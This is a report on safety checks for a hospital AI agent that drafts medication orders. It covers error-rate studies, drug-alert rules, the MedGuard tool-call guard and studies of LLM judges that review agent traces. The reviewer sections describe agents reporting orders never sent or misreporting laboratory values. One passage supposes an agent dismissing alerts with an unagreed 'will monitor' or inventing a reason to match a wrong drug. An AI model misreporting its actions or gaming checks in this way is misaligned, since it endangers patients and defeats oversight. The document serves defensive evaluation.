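*First, do NOHARM* tested language models' advice, which consisted largely of actions such as ordering a test, starting a drug or referring the patient, so it is closer to order entry than a study of summaries. The researchers took 100 cases in which a primary care doctor at Stanford had written to a specialist for help, and changed the details to protect the patients. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more was an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less was an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had put the action at the end of the scale. A language model then matched each answer to the list, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.80, compared with 0.78 between physicians).

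The first version of the study covered 31 models and found potentially severe errors in up to 22.2% of cases, according to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*. The 2026 update added ten variants of every case and focused on 20 models and four clinical tools, which search medical literature or guidelines before they answer. Its rates of such errors ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The two versions tested different sets of models, so the higher maximum doesn't mean that models became more dangerous. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Every model did worse when the researchers changed details of a case that shouldn't have affected the advice.

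More than 80% of the severe errors in *First, do NOHARM* were omissions. This partly reflects strict grading, because the grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions also involved counselling or follow-up, which a physician might leave out of a short reply too. Strict grading is still appropriate for an ordering agent, because the laboratory won't receive an order for a blood test that the agent only implies. In *PhysicianBench*, GPT-5.5 described some actions but never ordered them.

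These percentages describe potential harm in cases that were hard enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and would probably be lower for everyday problems. On advice to patients, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four language models gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions.

In October 2026 Doximity, which sells clinical AI software, published research in which its new dose-checking tool did better than popular general-purpose models. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports the company's claim that those models are rife with errors. The claim is plausible, since specialised clinical tools also did better in *First, do NOHARM*. But a vendor studying its rivals can choose the questions, the competing models and the scoring. A hospital shouldn't use the result as an error rate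 for Doximity's tool or for the general-purpose models unless someone without a product to sell has repeated the test.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

It would be convenient to average these results into one failure rate for medical AI. The average would be meaningless, because the studies count different things:

| Source | What the rate counts | Who judged | Omissions counted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
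| *Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes* | Drafts with an error | Physicians using the tool | Yes | 25% omissions, 20% inaccuracies, 2% hallucinations |
| Shah and colleagues | Errors per summary | A language model | No | 2.33 |
| Gao and colleagues | Errors per output | A language model | No | 0.73 |
| Auditor General of Ontario | Vendors with an error | Medical professionals | Yes | 12 of 20 recorded the wrong drug |
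| *First, do NOHARM* | Cases with a potentially severe error | A language model, using physicians' ratings | Yes | 2.9% to 24.6% |

The same tool can sound safe or dangerous depending on the unit used to report its errors. In the five Scout outputs that the Duke researchers checked by hand, about 2% of claims were wrong, which amounts to four errors across the five documents. In the first version of *First, do NOHARM*, the worst models made more than 40 severe errors per 100 cases, but no model made severe errors in more than 22.2% of cases, because some cases contained several errors.

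Two of the rates can be converted to a common unit, the share of summaries with at least one false statement:

1. In the discharge pilot, 20 of 100 drafts had an inaccuracy and 2 had a hallucination. Some drafts may have had both, so the share is between 20% and 22%.
2. In ChatEHR, half the summaries had at most one flagged statement. The other half had two or more, so the share is at least 50%.
3. If the flagged statements were scattered at random with an average of 2.33, the share of summaries with none would be e^(−2.33), or about 10%. That would put the share with at least one at 90%.
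4. Random scattering would also leave only 32% of summaries with at most one flag. The actual figure was 50%, so the errors tend to cluster, and the true share is probably somewhere between 50% and 90%.

By this comparison, ChatEHR's summaries are at least twice as likely as the discharge drafts to contain a false statement, but a program checked the summaries and physicians checked the drafts. If only 4 in 17 of the program's flags were real errors, as in the Duke sample, the average would fall to 0.55 false statements per summary. The share of summaries with at least one would fall to 42% if the errors were scattered randomly, or lower if they were clustered. Busy physicians will also miss some errors that a program would find by comparing every sentence with the record. Most of the apparent difference between the tools could therefore come from how they were checked, and the data don't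 show which tool is more accurate.

Severity ratings are even harder to convert between studies. The physicians in the discharge pilot graded both the level of harm and how likely it was. *First, do NOHARM* counted an error as severe only if three physicians agreed. If one physician's opinion had been enough, the severe error rate would have been at least as high for the same model advice.

The studies also differ in whether they counted errors before or after a person had worked on the text. The rates in the table are all for uncorrected output. In the randomised part of the Duke study, by contrast, 20 clinical staff completed tasks with Scout or with the ordinary record system, checking Scout's work as they went. Physicians who didn't know which method the staff had used scored the results from 0 to 10. Although Scout's raw output contained errors, accuracy was about the same with Scout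 as without it (0.20 points higher, 95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.61), and completeness was 0.84 points higher.

Human editing does not always help. *First, do NOHARM* includes a randomised study in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases, some with help from GPT-5.4. Their plans were better with the model's help but still scored below those of leading models working alone. In the transcripts, physicians often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. A hospital therefore can't take a published error rate for drafts and subtract a standard amount for human review.

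### Omissions and inventions

Several of these results suggest that language models leave things out more often than they make things up. In the discharge pilot, omissions were 12 times as common as hallucinations. Among the Ontario scribes, those from 17 vendors missed key details and those from 9 invented something. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models for harm from omission and from commission, and every model did worse on omission. Average scores were 0.79 to 2.28 for omission and at most 0.61 for commission. The judge, Claude Opus, was also one of the six models and received the best omission score. That is a reason to distrust the ranking, but it doesn't explain why all six models did worse on omission.

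The pattern is much weaker if false statements include inaccuracies as well as inventions. By that count, 25 drafts in the discharge pilot had omissions and 20 to 22 had false statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Ontario, invented information was not rare, and 12 vendors' tools recorded the wrong drug. A hospital told only that hallucinations affect 2% of drafts could badly underestimate how often the text is wrong.

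Comparisons with clinicians give mixed results:

- *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* covered 100 admissions. The model's summaries were at least as complete as the physicians' but contained more invented statements. Physicians who revised both kinds to a common standard changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of their colleagues'.
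- *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) used 100 randomly chosen stays at UCSF. There the model's summaries were less comprehensive and contained more errors, though with a low potential for harm, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025).
- *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated primary care records. Raters noted 11 errors in the AI's summaries, only one of which they called a hallucination, and 12 in the clinicians'. Where they preferred the AI's version, one reason was that it hadn't left out important information.

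In the studies that counted both, the models' omissions were more common than their inventions. Together, the studies don't show that models omit more than doctors do. Doctors also omit a lot, and omissions made up more than a third of the prescribing errors in EQUIP.

The number of omissions also depends on how thoroughly researchers look for them. *First, do NOHARM* compared each answer with a long list of possible actions, which gave it many chances to find omissions. The judges for ChatEHR and Scout had no such list and counted no omissions. Someone reviewing an agent's drafts has the same problem, because they see only what the agent wrote. To count omissions fairly, a hospital has to decide what should have happened before it looks at the agent's output. This is easy for potassium. The hospital can pull every result below 3.5 from the past month, have a pharmacist mark which patients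 needed replacement, and then check how many of them the agent drafted an order for.

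## Rule-based checks on orders and on the agent's tool calls

A rule that rejects any single dose above a set maximum can catch an order for 400 mEq of potassium without a language model, and it gives the same result every time. Order entry systems already apply such rules to doctors' orders and can apply them to an agent's drafts. Agents also need a newer kind of rule that checks the data they read from the record and the requests they send back.

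### What the rules compare

Most hospitals buy their drug rules as a medication knowledge base, a commercial database of dose limits, interactions and other hazards that works inside the order entry system. The Leapfrog Group, an American non-profit organisation that rates hospitals, runs a yearly test of how many dangerous orders these rules catch. Classen, Longhurst and colleagues (2023), in *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance*, give the average scores of 112 hospitals in 2017 and 2018. The examples in this table are invented, and the real test covers many drugs:

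| Rule | Example of an order it should catch | Test orders caught |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | Penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy | 98% |
| Route | Concentrated potassium injected straight into a vein | 94% |
| Single dose | 400 mEq of potassium instead of 40 | 88% |
| Daily dose | 40 mEq of potassium every hour | 88% |
| Interaction | Potassium with spironolactone, which makes the body retain potassium | 78% |
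| Duplicate | Potassium that a colleague has already ordered | 70% |
| Laboratory result | Potassium for a patient whose level is already high | 52% |
| Monitoring | A drug that needs follow-up blood tests, ordered without them | 33% |
| Diagnosis | Potassium tablets for a patient with a narrowed gullet | 32% |
| Age | A strong sedative for a frail 85-year-old | 31% |

Rules about allergies and doses need only the order and a few basic facts about the patient. Rules about diagnoses work only if someone has coded the diagnosis and kept it up to date. The laboratory rule is probably the most important for the potassium order, because the agent's dosing instruction doesn't account for kidney function. The hospitals' systems caught only about half of the test orders in the laboratory category.

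A dose limit also has to allow the largest dose a patient may need. Under the potassium rule used here, a patient at 2.7 mmol/L needs 80 mEq, so the limit can't be lower than that, and an order for 80 mEq will pass even when the patient needs only 40. A hospital could write a stricter rule for the agent. Since the protocol is a formula, ordinary software can fetch the latest potassium result, calculate the dose and reject any draft order that differs.

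Many alerts appear as pop-ups on the ordering screen. When an agent creates an order through FHIR, the same rules may not run, or they may run without anyone seeing the alert. Before relying on these rules, a hospital should send a few dangerous orders to its test system through the agent's own connection and check whether the rules catch them.

### Hard stops and warnings

*Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, distinguishes soft stops from hard stops. A soft stop is a warning that the clinician usually only has to acknowledge to continue. A hard stop blocks the order, or allows it only after a substantial step such as a call to a pharmacist. For potassium, a hospital might use a soft stop for a possible interaction and a hard stop for a dose of 400 mEq.

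Some hospitals build the hard stop into the order menu. Vincristine, a cancer drug, is usually fatal if injected into the fluid around the spine, so these hospitals' menus offer only injection into a vein, and prescribers have no warning to dismiss. A menu doesn't restrict an agent that writes its own FHIR requests, so the server has to refuse any route or dose that isn't on the same allowed list.

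Hard stops can injure patients too. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, mentions an alert that was almost a hard stop and caused clinically important delays in treatment. This is a good reason to use hard stops sparingly on doctors, who sometimes have to break a rule to treat an unusual patient. A hospital can use more of them on an agent, because a blocked draft can go to a doctor, who can still write the order herself. If the software tells the doctor at once, the patient waits about as long as he would have without the agent.

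### How many dangerous orders the systems catch

To take the Leapfrog test, a hospital enters 10 to 14 invented patients into its live record system, with diagnoses and laboratory results. A clinician then tries to place both dangerous and harmless drug orders for them and notes every alert. Almost all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. The score is the share of dangerous orders that trigger an alert or a block. Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many alerts on the harmless orders.

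Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020) found in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, a study of 2,314 hospitals, that the average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. Scores for basic rules, such as those for allergies and single doses, rose from 69.8% to 85.6%, while scores for advanced rules, such as those for laboratory results and diagnoses, reached only 46.1%. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* that more recent scores average about 75%.

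Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) requires hospitals to enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders through a system whose software, when tested, alerts on at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors. The share of hospitals meeting this standard rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025, according to Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026). Despite this progress, a system that meets the standard may still let up to 40% of the test's dangerous orders through without an alert.

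The rules are often better than these scores suggest. Co and colleagues tested Medi-Span, a widely used knowledge base, with every alert switched on, and it scored 94%. Hospitals using the same product averaged 65.7% in 2018, with scores from 24.2% to 100%. The product caught all the orders that could kill the patient, while the hospitals caught 81.2%. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, and the company has an interest in blaming the hospitals' settings, but other data support their findings. In 2024, scores ranged from 26% to 89% within one group of 16 hospitals that all had the same record system and knowledge base. A hospital approving an agent therefore needs its own score rather than a national average.

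Hospitals switch alerts off mainly to spare their staff, and this reason doesn't apply to software. A hospital could keep its doctors' alert settings and run the full set of rules on the agent's drafts, so the agent can correct a draft before anybody reads it. The hospital would have to test this carefully, because an agent may respond to a false alarm by changing a correct order.

It isn't clear how much a better score protects patients. Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which hospitals had four fewer preventable adverse drug events per 100 admissions for every 5% increase in their score. The difference seems too large for alerts alone to explain, since Bates found only 6.5 adverse drug events of any kind per 100 admissions. Hospitals that set up their alerts carefully are probably careful about other things too.

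### How often clinicians override warnings

The Leapfrog score measures whether a warning appears, not whether it stops the order. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. The range was 82% to 97% for dose alerts and 74% to 97% for alerts about kidney function.

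When reviewers checked the charts, they judged 44% to 89% of dose-alert overrides to be appropriate, often because the doctor planned to monitor the patient or the patient had tolerated the drug before. For drug-interaction alerts, the share ranged from 0% to 95%, so it depends on the hospital and on the reviewers' criteria. All five of the studies that looked for adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides found an increase.

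Newer figures are similar. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* covers all kinds of pop-up alerts at one institution in the first half of 2023. Of about 1,500 alerts, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Clinicians overrode these 11 about 95% of the time and the rest about 75% of the time. Narrowly targeted alerts can be overridden much less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes a warning that appeared only for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode it in 37% of 2,361 cases.

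False alarms are a major problem with rule-based checks. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, 10.5% of 374,133 drug orders triggered an alert. Reviewers judged only 7.3% of a sample of 382 alerts clinically relevant. The sample covered drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts may be higher. At the same alert rate, an agent that drafts 100,000 drug orders a year would trigger 10,500 alerts, or about 29 a day.

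The agent in the earlier example makes 500 severe errors a year. If the hospital's rules scored 75%, they would raise an alert on 375 of these errors and miss 125. If clinicians then overrode 90% of the alerts regardless of merit, the rules would stop only about 38 errors. The real number should be higher, because doctors probably pay more attention to a warning about a fatal dose than to most others. But even if clinicians heeded every alert, 125 severe errors would be left for the other checks, and the hospital can let only 10 through.

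The hospital also has to decide what the agent may do when a draft order triggers an alert. The safest arrangement is probably to let the agent revise the draft but never dismiss the alert, and to show the doctor both the alert and the change. If the agent could dismiss alerts, it could enter "will monitor", the most common reason given in the override studies, when nobody had agreed to do the monitoring.

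### Checking the agent's tool calls

A dose rule can't detect that the agent calculated the dose from yesterday's potassium result, or that the order got lost on its way to the server. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (*MedToolFault and MedGuard*, 2026) built MedGuard for such problems. It sits between the agent and the record server and intercepts the tool calls.

When the agent asks for a laboratory result, MedGuard does the following:

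1. It fetches the result from the authoritative record, in case the agent has received an outdated copy.
2. If the server has split a long list into pages, it fetches the remaining pages, so that the agent doesn't miss a newer result.
3. It checks that every result carries the number of the requested patient and the code of the requested test. If the data belong to someone else, it fetches the right patient's record and never relabels the wrong data.
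4. It keeps final, amended and corrected results and drops preliminary ones.

MedGuard also retries a failed request a limited number of times and repairs search terms that the server no longer accepts. If the agent has received yesterday's potassium of 4.1, these steps replace it with today's 3.1. They don't help if the agent requests the wrong patient's results, because MedGuard checks the results against the patient the agent named.

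Writing an order is harder to protect. Suppose the agent sends the order for 40 mEq, the server saves it, and the reply gets lost. The agent sees only a timeout. If it tries again, the record will contain two orders for 40 mEq, and the patient may receive 80. If it never tries again, this patient is safe, but the next one may get no potassium, because the agent sees the same timeout when the server hasn't saved anything.

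MedGuard settles the question by looking at the record before and after:

1. Before sending the order, it searches the patient's record for matching potassium orders. Here it finds none.
2. It sends the order and receives the timeout.
3. It searches again and compares the two lists.
4. If exactly one new matching order has appeared, it treats the order as saved and sends nothing more. If none has appeared, it sends the order once more. If there are several, or the search fails, it leaves the outcome open.

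In the last case a person should look at the record before anyone orders more potassium. The order entry system's own duplicate rule might also catch an extra 40 mEq, but hospitals' systems caught only 70% of duplicates in the Leapfrog test.

### Results of the fault test

Zhan and colleagues tested MedGuard on tasks from *MedAgentBench* after planting six types of fault in the tools: changed search terms, temporary server errors, stale or incomplete results, another patient's data, conflicting sources, and timeouts that leave the outcome of an order unclear. Unlike the original test software, theirs carries out the agent's orders, so it can detect duplicates. A run counted as a success only if the answer was right, the required order was in the record, and the agent had made no forbidden change, such as a duplicate order or one for the wrong patient.

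The study tested eight small open models, one of them in two modes. On tasks that a model could complete when no fault was present, it failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of the runs with a fault. MedGuard raised success on those tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode gained the most. Across all tasks, it succeeded 87.8% of the time without faults, 44.8% with faults, and 88.6% with both faults and MedGuard.

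Blind retries can duplicate orders. In 60 runs where the server saved the order but the reply timed out, Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode made 51 duplicates when ordinary software retried failed calls, and five without that software. With MedGuard, no model made a duplicate in these runs.

MedGuard didn't make every model safer, though. This table shows five of the models. Its last column counts the runs that left a forbidden change in the record, out of 202 runs in which the task required an order and the tools had a fault:

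| Model | Success without faults | Success with faults | With faults and MedGuard | Runs with a forbidden change, before and after adding MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 36 → 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2% | 47.5% | 75.6% | 73 → 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% | 67 → 5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 22 → 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 125 → 174 |

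A likely reason for the increases is that a fault sometimes stops a weak agent before it can write a bad order. MedGuard gets the agent past the fault, and the agent then writes the bad order. Forbidden changes also became more common with Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, the model that gained most, so the problem was not limited to weak agents. A vendor could easily hide such an increase by reporting only how many more tasks its agent completes.

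In another set of tasks, by contrast, MedGuard cut Qwen3.5's forbidden changes from 12 to zero, but the model's successes also fell, from 481 to 297 of 732. MedGuard had replaced the server's detailed error messages with a general one, so the model kept repeating the same faulty request and never wrote the order. On a ward, the safety record would show no forbidden changes even though patients were going without their potassium.

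MedGuard also depends on two conditions that a busy hospital may not meet. New orders must appear in the record immediately, and nobody else can be writing the same order at the same time. When Zhan and colleagues hid a saved order from the search that followed, all four models they tested failed all 60 runs. Under its rules, MedGuard finds no new order in this case and sends another 40 mEq. When a second writer added a matching order, the best-performing model, GPT-OSS-20B, still failed half of the 120 runs. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the server should record which request created which order, which would be more reliable, but they didn't test this.

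In tests by Zhan and colleagues, three of four models did clearly better with MedGuard's software checks than with instructions to follow a checklist for confirming the patient, the evidence and the outcome of each order. GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 69.4% of faulted runs with the checklist, 70.0% without it and 92.2% with MedGuard. MedGuard had no clear advantage over instructions on a separate set of questions that involved only reading records, so the case for enforcing checks in software is strongest where the agent writes orders.

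All these models are far smaller than the ones behind leading commercial agents, which may recover from faults much better. Real tools also mostly work, so failure rates from runs with planted faults don't predict how often an agent will fail on a ward. A hospital can find out more by planting the same faults in its non-live record system: saving an order but dropping the reply, showing new orders a few seconds late, and having a colleague order potassium at the same moment as the agent. It should then count missing orders as well as duplicates.

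### MEDIC at Amazon Pharmacy

Rules can also stop a language model's output before anyone sees it. Amazon Pharmacy tried this in an early system called MEDIC, which Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*. Doctors write directions in many styles, and technicians retype them in a standard form that patients can follow, such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily". A pharmacist then checks the result. If a technician types "daily" instead of "weekly" for methotrexate, a drug that suppresses the immune system, the patient takes seven times the intended dose, which can be fatal.

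MEDIC suggests the standard wording to the technician. It uses a small language model only to pick out the parts of the doctor's text, such as the dose, route and frequency, and fixed rules then assemble the sentence. MEDIC makes no suggestion if any of the following is true:

- A part conflicts with the pharmacy's drug database.
- The text gives more than one value for the same part.
- There is a dose but no verb, such as "take".
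- The frequency is missing.
- The drug is a tablet or capsule and the dose is missing.

When MEDIC gives no suggestion, the technician has to write the directions without help. MEDIC gave a suggestion for roughly 80% of prescriptions, a figure Amazon rounded heavily to keep the real one confidential.

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with a language model trained on 1.5 million past directions and no such rules. On 1,200 prescriptions, the other model made 1.51 times as many errors that could have reached the pharmacist. On the prescriptions where MEDIC's rules allowed a suggestion, however, the other model made only 0.58 times as many. MEDIC was therefore less accurate when it made suggestions, but it did better overall because it stopped on difficult cases, where the other model continued with misleadingly high confidence. An ordering agent could also benefit from rules that make it hand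 unclear cases to a doctor.

In live use, near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%) compared with Amazon's previous software. A near miss here is an error that the pharmacist caught and sent back. This is one of the few results from real pharmacy work, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed. The measure is also ambiguous, because near misses fall both when technicians make fewer errors and when pharmacists overlook more of them.

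MEDIC's other function compares what the technician typed with the doctor's original text and flags differences. In a test on stored data, it flagged 95.1% of errors. Its performance differed in live use, which Pais and colleagues attribute to unpredictable human behaviour, system limitations and poor data. Pharmacists had already caught all of the errors in the stored data, so the 95.1% doesn't measure how well MEDIC finds errors that pharmacists miss.

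Stanford University (2025) later reported that the ordinary language models the team tried first made more errors than the pharmacy's standard rule-based methods. Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones would probably do much better. MEDIC's task was also easier than an ordering agent's, because the doctor had already chosen the drug and dose.

### Errors that pass every rule

Most of these rules can't catch a missing order, which is a serious gap for potassium. Among the Finnish potassium incidents that Kurttila and colleagues reviewed, staff described disturbed blood salts in 16 of the 41 cases of omitted medicine but only 4 of the 149 cases of wrong concentration. A hospital can close part of this gap with a rule triggered by a laboratory result. For example, the software can alert the ward if a potassium below 3.5 has no replacement order after two hours. Such rules catch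 only omissions that somebody has anticipated.

A valid order for the wrong drug is even harder to catch. Suppose a doctor says "hydroxyzine 25 mg" for an itchy rash and the agent drafts hydralazine 25 mg, a drug for high blood pressure. The dose is normal, the patient isn't allergic to it, and it doesn't interact with the patient's other drugs. The order can pass every rule in the table at the start of this section, and MedGuard will ensure that it reaches the record exactly once. Such mistakes are plausible, since most of the AI scribes in the Ontario test recorded a wrong drug.

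A hospital could require a reason with every order and block orders where the drug doesn't fit the reason, such as hydralazine for itching. But if the agent also fills in the reason, it may write "high blood pressure" to match a drug it chose wrongly, and the order will pass the check. The reason therefore has to come from the doctor or from a diagnosis already in the record. If neither is available as a code, a person or another language model has to compare the order with the visit note to find the error.

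## Using a second language model to review orders

A second language model used as a reviewer, often called an LLM judge, can compare an order with the visit note, so it might catch the hydralazine that the agent drafted for an itchy rash. The judge takes no part in writing the order. It receives the task and some account of what the agent did, and it returns a verdict with a reason. Software can then hold a flagged order until a person looks at it.

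The hospital has to choose how much of the agent's work to pass on. For the potassium order, there are four layers:

- **The final answer:** "Potassium was 3.1. I have ordered 40 mEq."
- **The tool calls:** the request for the potassium results, and the drug order the agent sent.
- **The record's responses:** the results that came back, with their dates.
- **The agent's reasoning:** the text in which it works out the dose.

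### Planting errors in an agent's work

Neda Ghafouri compared these layers in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, published in November 2026. The study began with 193 correct runs of *MedAgentBench* tasks. Two open models had produced 137 of them, and Ghafouri scripted the other 56 from the benchmark's reference solutions. Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies, each with a single error from one of eight types. In one copy, for example, the agent orders ten times the right dose of potassium, and in another it reports an order it never sent. Six open models separately reviewed every original and copy.

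A simple count of caught errors would give full marks to a reviewer that flags everything. Ghafouri therefore compared each faulty copy with its own original, using a measure called paired discrimination:

**Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n**

Here n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ the number in which the reviewer flags only the faulty copy, and b₀₁ the number in which it flags only the correct original. If a reviewer flags only the copy in 45 of 60 pairs, only the original in 3, and both or neither in the other 12, its score is (45 − 3) / 60, or 0.70. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that flags everything or nothing scores 0. The score also equals the catch rate on the copies minus the false-alarm rate on their originals.

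The next table shows the six reviewers' average scores when they were instructed to examine each step. About three-quarters of the planted errors did not change the agent's final answer, so the table lists those errors separately.

| What the reviewer received | Δ, answer unchanged | Δ, answer changed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
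| The same, plus the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Reviewers that received only the final answer could not tell flawed runs from correct ones. This was inevitable when the error left the answer unchanged, because the reviewer received the same text for the flawed copy and the original. They did no better when the answer had changed, since they had nothing to compare it with. They also flagged more than half of the correct runs, so a hospital that counted only the bad orders they stopped could easily think they were working.

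Adding the record's responses raised discrimination by 0.39 across all errors. The gain was largest, at 0.64, when the agent had misreported a value. If the agent writes that potassium was 3.6 and therefore orders nothing, only the record can show that the result was 3.1.

Showing the reviewer the agent's reasoning gave no overall benefit, and it lowered discrimination on misreported values by 0.18, perhaps because the reasoning makes the false value look well supported. Rewording the reviewer's instructions or adding a safety checklist changed discrimination by at most 0.10. A hospital should therefore connect the reviewer to the record before refining the prompt's wording.

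The reviewers in this study received the same responses as the agent, so an outdated result would have misled both. Software like MedGuard, which fetches the current result, reduces that risk.

### Catch rates by type of error

Ghafouri also ran a rule-based checker on the same errors. The checker tests, for example, whether the patient number is right, whether the agent looked up the laboratory result before ordering, and whether the dose follows the formula. The reviewers here had all four layers.

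| Planted error | Number | Rule-based checker | Average reviewer | Majority of the six reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit, such as mg for mEq | 60 | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Order that contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
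| Misreported value | 60 | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Order reported but never sent | 60 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The rule-based checker and the reviewers tend to miss different kinds of errors. The checker missed every wrong code, because a valid code for the wrong drug breaks none of its rules, while the average reviewer caught 95% of them. The checker did better than the reviewers on orders that contradicted a laboratory result, which a formula can detect. Together, the checker and a majority of the reviewers caught 97% of the errors, a figure discussed in a later section.

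Misreported values were the hardest errors for the reviewers to catch. Ghafouri read 40 of the explanations reviewers gave when they wrongly judged a run safe. In nine, the reviewer had identified a contradiction between the reported value and the record but still passed the run. Voting made this weakness worse because a majority vote discards a correct warning from only one or two reviewers.

The reviewers caught 95% of skipped laboratory checks, but they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the correct originals, because paired discrimination for these errors was no higher than 0.74. Vendors who quote catch rates by type of error should also give false-alarm rates by type.

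MedGemma 27B, a medical version of the general model Gemma 3 27B, did worse than Gemma at reviewing orders, with a discrimination of 0.73 against 0.81. It missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five reviewers missed none. Nine cases are very few, however, and *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* found the reverse, with MedGemma scoring 0.24 and Gemma 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger general model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.46 there. Medical training is therefore not much of a reason to choose a reviewer, and a hospital should test each candidate on its own set of planted overdoses.

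These catch rates probably overstate the reviewers' ability to catch errors. Every dose error was tenfold, which is much easier to notice than a twofold error such as 80 mEq instead of 40. The tasks were also short and stated the rule to follow. But all six reviewers were open models with at most 120 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models may well do better.

Because the errors were planted, the results also don't show whether a model would notice its own mistakes. After allowing for the type of error, Ghafouri found no sign that reviewers favoured agents built on models from their own family. But these agents had done the task correctly before somebody edited the runs to add errors. If an agent orders hydralazine for itching because its underlying model has the drug's use wrong, a reviewer built on a model from the same family could have it wrong too.

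### Missing information

Reviewing models have particular trouble with omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested them on notes of medical consultations. They started with notes that contained every important fact from the transcript, then removed one fact from some copies, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, and added or altered something in others. The reviewing model received the transcript and one note, and judged whether the note was sound.

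Fox and colleagues measured how often the reviewer rated a flawed note lower than the intact version of the same note, counting ties as half. Chance is 0.5 on this scale, compared with 0 in Ghafouri's study. Eight versions of the reviewer scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

In practice, a reviewer has to judge a note without a complete version to compare it with. Among the versions of the reviewer that scored notes from 0 to 10, the best caught 8.3% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the complete ones, which is hardly better than flagging notes at random. Two versions that answered yes or no caught about 40% of the notes with an omission, but they also flagged about a third of the complete ones.

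The likely cause is that an invented drug leaves words on the page for the reviewer to compare with the transcript, while a missing allergy leaves nothing. Asking "is anything missing?" doesn't tell the model where to look. What helped was to have the model first list the facts in the transcript, and then check whether each one was in the note. Fox and colleagues tried this in two ways:

| Method | Notes with an omission caught | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
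|---|---|---|
| Separate steps for listing and checking each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One long prompt that does both | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the better method missed nearly two-thirds of the omissions. Both methods failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere, for example when the examination section left out a finding that the conclusion referred to.

Most of the tests used a single family of models and didn't let them reason before answering. Two of the eight versions were rerun on a Gemini model and showed the same gap between omissions and other errors, although one of them caught about 20% of omissions with at most 3.6% false alarms. Newer models may narrow the gap further. People don't seem to show this gap. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, whether or not they were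 omissions.

This seems to conflict with the table above, where the average reviewer caught 80% of the orders that the agent never sent. The results probably differ because Ghafouri's reviewers had an instruction specifying which order the agent should place, so they could check for that order. A reviewer on a ward often has no such instruction. The hospital can supply one by having software list every treatment the doctor mentioned in the visit and asking the reviewer to find the matching order for each.

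### How many of the warnings are real

A reviewer with a low false-alarm rate can still give mostly false alarms, because correct orders greatly outnumber wrong ones. Gemma 3 27B tied for the best discrimination in Ghafouri's study. It caught 85% of the errors and flagged about 2.6% of the correct runs. Applied to 100,000 orders, those rates give the following:

1. If 1% of the orders are wrong, there are 1,000 wrong orders and 99,000 correct ones.
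2. The reviewer flags 85% of the wrong orders, which is 850.
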